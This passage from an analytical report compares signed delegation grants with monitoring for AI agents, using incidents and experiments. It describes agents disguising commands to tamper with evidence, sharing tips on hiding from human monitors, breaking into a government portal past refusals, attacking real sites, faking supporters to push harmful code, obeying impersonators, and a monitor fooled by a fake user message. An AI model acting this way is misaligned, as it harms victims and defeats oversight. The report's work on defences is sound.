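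The agents also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, an agent had at some point disguised a command so that it appeared to run one thing while running another. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the log accurately recorded a command that no longer did what it appeared to do. Keeping the log out of the agents' reach prevents them from editing it, but the log still isn't evidence of what was executed.

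METR's account has its own limits. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. Their review did not cover how OpenAI handled the alarms, so the dates in the list above rely on OpenAI's own statements.

Agents also met on a wiki that anyone can edit without a credential. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits there by AI agents, which shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. With signed identities, the moderators could have known whom to contact, and this is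 one of the few cases in these incidents where proof of identity would have saved time.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The Hugging Face agents had been told to hack something, but in June an OpenAI agent broke into a government website while doing ordinary research. The agent, an internal one without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions through the public reporting page.

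It used no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records, and the government considered the impact minor.

The OpenAI agent had neither a credential nor permission, and the Medicare web portal did refuse it. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that blocks were clearly telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. The portal therefore failed one of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor, that every attempt must pass through the check.

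Requiring signed grants would have helped only if the portal had checked the grant before its faulty code handled the request. It would also have been odd for a page that gives statistics to the public. The obvious fix would have been to repair or retire the old system, and the minister responsible has since asked for the data to move to a newer government site.

Detection took far longer than at Hugging Face:

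| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 24 September | The Australian public learns of the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only by going back over billions of training and test runs. It reported the breach by email to an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The government's own monitoring seems to have contributed nothing to the discovery. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. At a parliamentary hearing in October,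 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also records his explanation that OpenAI waited a month to report the breach because it wanted to understand more of the facts first.

This incident illustrates the premise that a receiving party can't see the other side's monitoring. OpenAI held the only useful records, and the victim depended on OpenAI to check them and tell it about the breach. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notifying victims was at their discretion. On 10 November Albanese announced that reporting would become compulsory and that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. The government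 plans to introduce the law in 2027. A duty to report would give the victim some of the information from the operator's monitoring, but only after the event.

Faster monitoring seems to shorten the delay in notification. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches its models live during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he credited this with letting OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. The Medicare notice took 83 days, about 40 times as long. But 48 hours is much too slow to stop an agent that needs a few minutes, and the figure comes from the company whose conduct parliament was examining.

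These cases are also a small part of what OpenAI has found. By the time of the October hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of records. The hearing alone covered at least five Australian government websites. Most of the incidents behind the notices have no public timeline that could be used to answer the three questions.

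### Tests that reached real organisations

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed three cases, described by Lu and Bengio, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. An outside company was running security exercises much like ExploitGym. The agents were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. The agents treated real systems as part of the exercise and got in by basic methods, helped by weak passwords and services that required no login.

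OpenAI had a similar case in a test run by Irregular, one of its outside testing partners. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), this test environment, too, was connected to the internet by mistake. The target's made-up name happened to be the address of a real website, and the model exploited that site.

The agents in these cases did have permission, but only to attack fictional targets. Suppose the tester had put that permission in a signed grant. In the case of the coinciding name, the grant would have contained the real website's address, so the request would have matched it. The request would still have failed the root key check, the first of the eight in the freight example, because the tester's signature isn't valid for a website the tester doesn't own. That check works only at the receiving end. A gateway on the tester's side that compared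 the action with the grant would have let the attack through.

Checks by the receiving service look most valuable in the Anthropic cases. Almost any identity check would have stopped an agent that got in through a service requiring no login, and strong keys in place of weak passwords would probably have stopped others. But the organisations needed these ordinary precautions against human attackers anyway. Proof of delegation from one agent to another is a much more specialised control, and nothing in the accounts suggests that its absence made the difference. Some of the break-ins also used a software flaw that an identity check might not have stopped.

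A working network barrier on the testers' side would have prevented all of these incidents, regardless of how strong the victims' passwords were. Anthropic seems to draw the same lesson, as its spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the field needs stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. Nobody noticed the Anthropic breaches until the company later reviewed its records. The models' own judgement was an unreliable substitute for these controls. An older model carried on after concluding that its target was probably real, while a newer model in another case reached the same conclusion and stopped.

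The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a different problem because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. One agent was supposed to attack a simulated target. It found a real public software project with a similar name and submitted harmful code to it, in an attempt to get systems connected to the target to install the code later. It invented several online identities to make the change appear to have independent support, and it kept pressing the project's maintainer after the harmful code was discovered.

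Of the incidents here, this one comes closest to a false claim about who is behind a request. Requiring proof that each supporter was a separate, real person would have exposed the pretence, but it would not have shown that the code was harmful. Someone had to read the code to discover that. Open software projects routinely accept contributions from strangers, so the maintainer had no list of authorised contributors to check a grant of authority against.

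### A waitlist and a two-hour exposure

Most of these agents were taking security tests, some with their safeguards switched off. Lu and Bengio also retell a case from ordinary life, first reported by ABC News. An Australian who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class asked his personal agent whether it could move him up. The agent used a Claude model and ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal assistants. It found that the gym's booking interface didn't check whose reservation a request would cancel. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved its user to third. He hadn't asked it to remove anyone and told it to undo the change at once, but it couldn't restore the reservation.

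The flaw here was the missing check on the interface. The agent was entitled to act only on its own user's place in the queue. A receiving-side check would have blocked the cancellation, so this case supports the demand for verification better than the others. But the gym didn't need a chain of signatures, because it could have compared the request with its own records of who had made each reservation. Signed grants would have been useful if the other customer's agent had asked to give up her place, because the gym's records wouldn't show whether she had agreed.

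Detection could hardly have been faster, and it still came too late. The user noticed immediately, but the action was irreversible.

Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a Meta agent that exposed sensitive data in March 2026. Only the third question has a clear answer here, because two hours passed before anyone caught the exposure. Whether the agent misused a permission or acted without one depends on whether it was entitled to read the data. Either way, it was Meta's agent inside Meta, so the company could in principle have checked the agent's permissions against its own records, as in Ibrahim and Li's design.

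### The answers compared

None of these agents got in by claiming that another company had authorised it. A check by the receiver would most plainly have worked at the gym and at the services without a login, and in those cases the missing check was old and simple. However, security tests are heavily overrepresented among these incidents, and an agent ordered to break into something has little use for a forged purchase approval. Agents that trade with each other might fail in other ways.

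In the table, the third column contains judgements. The other columns follow the published accounts.

| Incident | Valid credential or permission? | Would a check of delegated authority have refused? | Seen in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board | Yes, a shared credential | Only if software outside the agents had enforced it | Yes, but the tests continued |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Working credentials that belonged to other people | Probably for the copied credentials, but not for the software flaws | Earlier warnings were in time, but the alarm that exposed the attack was not |
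| Medicare portal | No | Probably not, because the agent went around the refusals | No |
| Anthropic models in misconfigured tests | Only for fictional targets | Yes where there was no login, probably for weak passwords | No |
| UK test agent and the software project | No | Proof of identity would have exposed the false supporters, but not the harmful code | Only after it had contacted real people |
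| Gym waitlist | Only for the user's own place | Yes, by a simple look-up | Yes, but nobody could undo it |
| Meta's internal agent | Unclear | Unclear | No, it took two hours |

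## Experiments on agents that trust other agents, and on controls to stop them

False claims of authority rarely appear in the public incidents, but that may only be because few people have tried them on agents. In experiments, researchers can test such claims deliberately. They can also switch a single control on and off to see its effect, which is impossible with a past incident.

### Asking agents for things that belong to someone else

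In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers probe six agents for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind the gym booking, and used either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each could run any command on its own virtual machine, use email and the chat service Discord, and rewrite its own instruction files. Each had an owner who controlled its settings. Everyone else was a non-owner with no authority over the agent, and many of the attacks began with a plain request from a non-owner.

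The agents often did what the researchers asked. Two agents listed, created and transferred files for a researcher even when her requests had no clear purpose. Another researcher accused an agent of breaching privacy, told it that time was short, and asked for a table of recent emails. He got 124 records, mostly of messages that had nothing to do with him, and then the contents of nine emails. A different agent refused to give out a social security number from an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the number.

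Nobody posed as the owner in these cases, so better proof of identity would have changed little by itself. The agents mostly refused requests that looked suspicious and granted the rest, whoever was asking. Nothing outside the model restricted whose mail it could hand over.

Other attacks did depend on a false identity. One researcher changed his Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID number had not changed, and it refused him. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where the agent accepted him as the owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its name and gave him administrator access.

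After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to report a made-up emergency. The agent emailed its whole mailing list with her accusations against a named person.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID number into the agent's standing instructions. This would help on Discord, but the model would have to compare the numbers each time, which ordinary software could do more reliably. The researchers expect the problem to be harder when agents work across many services without stable account numbers, and they warn that any system that relies on a displayed identity is vulnerable. This is a good argument for verifying who is asking, but it doesn't show that agents need chains of signed grants, because checking Discord's own account numbers would have exposed the false Chris.

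Bad instructions also spread from agent to agent. A researcher persuaded an agent to keep a link to a shared "constitution", which he could edit, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, the agent emailed another agent to try to make it shut down. It also sent the constitution to another agent unprompted. The agent really did send both messages, so a signature on either would have been valid.

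The agents were sometimes more cautious. One flagged another's obedience to a researcher as the result of manipulation, and the two worked out a safety policy together. An agent also refused every attempt to make it broadcast hidden instructions to others.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often. Several researchers had failed with the false name before one found the private-channel route, and the team did not record every failed attempt. The study also had no control group. Its agents had almost no restrictions, so it can't show which restriction would have helped most.

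Most of the false claims also came from people. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) provides the closest thing to a controlled result on requests from other agents. It rebuilt the 11 main cases from *Agents of Chaos* and ran each on six models. In the case about unsafe behaviour spreading between agents, one of the six models made the dangerous call. This shows that such spread can happen under controlled conditions, but a single scenario is far too little to estimate a rate.

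### A gateway that knows who is asking

Kodathala's own remedy, aiAuthZ, is a gateway that runs on a separate machine, where the agent can't read or change its rules. It works in two stages:

1. *Identifying the user.* The user's software attaches a message authentication code to every message, made with a secret key that the gateway also holds. The code covers the user's name, the session, a hash of the message, a one-time number and the time. The gateway records who sent the latest valid message.
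2. *Checking the call.* Before the agent uses a tool, it must ask the gateway. The gateway looks up whether that user may use the tool, whether the file, web address or recipient is on a permitted list, and whether the agent has made too many calls.

The conversation can still include a claim that the owner approved something, but the gateway ignores it because text can't change which user the gateway has on record.

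Kodathala classifies seven of the 11 cases as failures of identity or authorisation. Two more involve exhausted resources, such as a mail server that ran out of space, and the last two are outside the gateway's scope. All 11 come from staged attacks in the same two-week study and its follow-up, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are in ordinary use.

Two of the labels also look wrong when set beside the original study:

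- Kodathala sets aside one case as an owner's own destructive choice. In the original, a non-owner asked the agent to wipe its email setup and confirmed the request twice.
- The case labelled "cross-agent propagation" counts as one of the seven. Going by its place in the list, it corresponds to a case in which one agent taught another to download research papers, with no unauthorised action at all. Harmful instructions did spread between agents in the constitution case, but Kodathala counts that one separately.

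The two corrections cancel out, so seven is still a fair total.

In the main test, 15 models faced eight attack scenarios from the same study. Kodathala ran each scenario five times and counted a failure if the model made the dangerous call even once. By this measure, the models failed in 44 of the 116 combinations of model and scenario tested. Claude Fable 5 refused every attack, while Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the set, refused half of them. With the gateway on, no dangerous call got through.

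The test's design nearly guaranteed the zero, because the test identified the caller to the gateway as a non-owner and the gateway's rules reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Kodathala acknowledges this and emphasizes instead that the outcome no longer depends on the model, which is a real advantage given how widely the models differed.

Removing parts of the system is more informative. Kodathala tested three versions on nine cases, the seven about authority and the two about resources:

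| Version | Cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Full gateway | 9 of 9 |
| Rules about tools and their arguments, without identifying the user | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens, without rules about individual calls | 0 of 9 |

The top two rows differ in five cases, all of them attacks with a tool that the owner may use and a stranger may not. A gateway that can't distinguish the owner from a stranger has to allow the tool for both or forbid it for both. Both versions have an enforcement point, so the difference comes from verifying the user's identity.

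The bottom row shows a limit of signed grants. A delegation token proves that the owner gave the agent some power, and it stays valid when a stranger talks the agent into using that power. For this comparison, Kodathala wrote simplified versions of two published designs instead of running the original software. The version with tokens is only modelled on Prakash's AIP, so the zero doesn't measure AIP itself. Prakash would also expect companies to combine AIP with a policy layer.

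The ablation also doesn't test whether one company can prove to another what an agent sent. The gateway holds the same secret keys as its users, so it could forge any of their messages. Its records therefore can't serve as proof for an outsider who distrusts its operator. Macaroons have the same limitation.

### What the gateway costs and misses

The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. Its refusal of legitimate work was a bigger drawback. Kodathala tested it with two models on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while exposed to hidden text meant to redirect it. The test restricted payments to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. But it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and when there was no attack, the share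 of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%.

No attack had succeeded against either model without a defence, so the gateway only made things worse overall for these models and tasks. A rival defence, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, did worse on security, with two out of 20 attacks succeeding against one model.

Kodathala attributes the seven blocks to the list of payees. The user's identity made no difference, because an agent that follows hidden text in a bank statement is still acting for the user who asked for the statement. This case resembles the toner order and supports the view that preventing misuse of permission requires a rule about the action.

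The gateway also has to be the only way to reach a tool, a condition Anderson's panel listed in 1972. In trials with two kinds of agent software, Kodathala left the built-in tools for commands, files and web access switched on, and the model used them for the sensitive action without going through the gateway. Kodathala's strongest fix is to keep all passwords on the gateway, which fills them in only after approving a call. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no password to use.

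### How to combine several warnings

An enforcement point often has more than one signal to go on, and someone must decide how to combine them. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, compared three ways of doing so for coding agents that propose changes to files:

- *Separate gates.* The system refuses a change if any single check fails.
- *A risk score.* The system adds up weighted warnings and refuses only if the total reaches a threshold.
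- *A permission check.* The system looks only at the declared file path and the form of the change.

The test set held 87 harmful changes, each using a different trick, and 87 harmless changes of matching types. The correct response was refusal for 63 of the harmful changes and human review for the other 24. All three methods judged every case.

| Method | Let through, of the 63 that called for refusal | Harmless changes refused, of 87 |
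|---|---|---|
| Separate gates | 0 | 2 |
| Risk score with the weights from a vendor's example | 56 | 0 |
| Permission check | 38 | 0 |

The vendor's example filters messages by adding up three weighted probabilities and quarantining any message whose total reaches 0.6. Zabolotnii applied the same weights and threshold to coding, with 0.45 for a file outside the permitted area, 0.30 for a leaked password and 0.25 for tampering with tests. No single warning can reach the threshold, so the system allows a change that leaks a password and does nothing else.

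Zabolotnii proves when the two approaches agree. Suppose each warning is either on or off, every weight *w* is positive, and each warning appears alone in at least one case. Then the score makes the same decisions as the separate gates exactly when the threshold τ satisfies:

0 < τ ≤ the smallest weight

After tuning, the risk score matched the gates on every case, including the two wrong refusals. The score and the gates agree only when one warning is enough to refuse. The important choice is whether a good result on one check may make up for a bad result on another.

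Some of the tricks that got past the permission check used a path that looked permitted but was a link to a forbidden file. A signature on the request wouldn't stop these tricks, because the signed grant does allow the path in the request. The checking software has to follow the link to catch them.

The perfect score in the table came after Zabolotnii repaired the checks. On the first run, the gates had let through seven of the changes that called for review. To test the repaired system on unfamiliar attacks, Zabolotnii had an AI model from another company write 124 new cases without seeing the checks. The gates let through 35 of the 79 harmful ones. Excluding attacks that the checks were never meant to catch and correcting two faults in the test reduced this to 16 of 62, or about 26%. The tuned risk score let through exactly the same cases, because the checks had raised no warnings about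 them for any rule to combine.

This study varies how an enforcement point decides, so it isolates one part of blocking. Everything in it is constructed, and it covers only coding. Zabolotnii withdrew an earlier count of 280 cases after finding that most were near-copies of each other, which is a good reason to distrust large round totals in this field. The original checks are private, so nobody else can rerun them.

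Zabolotnii cites an experiment by other researchers that matters more for the dispute over monitoring. They had a language model rate the risk of each tool call from 0 to 10, and held every call rated 3 or more until a person decided. When they inserted a fake message that appeared to come from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the action was rated below 3. The monitor had no way to detect that the message was fake. Verifying the user's messages would probably have blocked this attack, so monitoring can also fail because verification is missing.

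### Testing what an agent claims to do

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, open-source software that tests whether an A2A card describes its agent correctly, which the card's signature doesn't show.

AgentTrust generates test requests from the card. If an agent claims to look up current weather, AgentTrust might ask it for the weather in Paris, which it should answer, and ask it to schedule a meeting tomorrow at two, which it should refuse. AgentTrust also sends requests just outside the claimed ability, such as how much snow Boston had last winter. A language model rates each answer between 0 and 1. If AgentTrust has access to the agent's traces, it also checks which tools the agent used.

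The traces matter because an agent's words and actions can differ. An agent might use a tool that it never declared, then reply that it only handles weather. The reply alone would get a high rating, but with the trace, AgentTrust sets the agent's whole score to zero. If the agent uses a declared tool for a request it should have refused, AgentTrust halves the rating for that answer. An agent that answers a weather question without looking anything up gets zero for that answer.

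AgentTrust is a form of monitoring before deployment. It checks whether an agent stays within its declared skills, which a signature can't do. But it doesn't test whether the agent checks who has the authority to instruct it. A weather agent could stay within its declared skills and still take orders from anyone.

Red Hat has published no measured results, so nobody can yet say how many violations appear in the traces but not in the answers. The software tests one exchange at a time, and it may miss tools that an agent rarely uses. The model that rates the answers may miss the same problems as the tested agent, or a hostile agent may learn to write answers that it rates highly. A good result also goes out of date when the agent changes. Zhou's tool hashes could help by showing a client whether the agent still has the tools it had during the test.

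### No direct comparison so far

None of these four studies compares verification with monitoring directly.

| Study | What varied | Compared with | What the result isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | The attacks | No control group | No control |
| Kodathala, 15 models | The gateway, on or off | The model's own refusals | Blocking |
| Kodathala, nine cases | Identification of the user | A gateway without it | Verification of identity, where blocking already exists |
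| Zabolotnii | The rule for combining warnings | A risk score and a permission check | Part of blocking |
| Red Hat | Access to traces, in the design | Answers alone | Nothing yet, as there are no figures |

Kodathala comes nearest to comparing monitoring with cryptographic verification. A filter for harmful content flagged only four of the eight attack scenarios, while the gateway blocked every attempt. But the attacks read like ordinary requests, so a monitor built to spot unauthorised actions might have done much better. The earlier experiments don't provide the comparison either, because Wang and colleagues tested no signed grants and the record in He and Yu's system never raised an alarm.

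A fair comparison has to deal with a problem of timing. A signature check normally refuses a request before it takes effect, while a monitor often raises an alarm afterwards. If researchers simply compared the usual versions, the signature check might win only because it acted sooner. They should therefore vary the evidence separately from the response:

| Evidence about the request | Refuse before the action | Alert a person afterwards |
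|---|---|---|
| Signed grants | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| Monitoring of behaviour | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |
| Both | Condition 5 | Condition 6 |

A seventh condition would use neither. Every condition should identify agents in the same way, by an ordinary login. Otherwise the experiment couldn't show whether evidence of identity or evidence of authorisation had helped. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish between the two.

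The freight example would make a suitable test. Agents for three simulated companies would handle mostly legitimate bookings. Some actions would be unauthorised, either because the request has no valid grant, like the €1,200 booking, or because it misuses a valid one, like the toner order. Each company's monitor should see only its own systems, as in real life. Some safeguards that Zabolotnii proposes for a future field study would also work here. Two qualified people would label every action before anyone adds a fault, and researchers would then run matched copies with and without the fault.

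The attacks would need two rounds, the first written by people who don't know the defences and the second by people who know them well. The second round should include stolen keys and false reports to the monitor, since each control fails in its own way.

The main result would be the number of unauthorised actions that took effect. Researchers should also record the money still missing after refunds, the delay, and the hours people spent on review. They should set each control to refuse the same share of legitimate requests, perhaps 1%, because otherwise a stricter control could score better just by refusing more.

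The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 10% of the unauthorised actions succeed under one control and 5% under the other, researchers would need about 430 unauthorised actions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes the groups are independent, and using matched copies might reduce the number. The 430 actions should be different attacks, not repeats of a few.

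Even then the winner would depend on the mix of attacks. Let *q* be the share of unauthorised actions that are requests from another company's agent without a valid grant. Let *v₁* and *m₁* be the shares of those requests that verification and monitoring stop, and *v₂* and *m₂* the shares they stop of everything else. If verification is better at the first kind and monitoring at the rest, verification stops more actions in total when:

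q > (m₂ − v₂) / [(v₁ − m₁) + (m₂ − v₂)]

Suppose signed grants stop 95% of unauthorised actions requested without a valid grant and 5% of the rest, while monitoring stops 60% and 50%. Verification then prevents more unauthorised actions than monitoring if *q*, the share requested without a valid grant, is above 0.45 / 0.80, or about 56%. In the imaginary Year A, *q* was 70%, so verification would prevent more. In Year B it was 3%, so monitoring would prevent far more. An experiment could replace the four invented success rates with measured ones, but *q* has to come from agents in real use.
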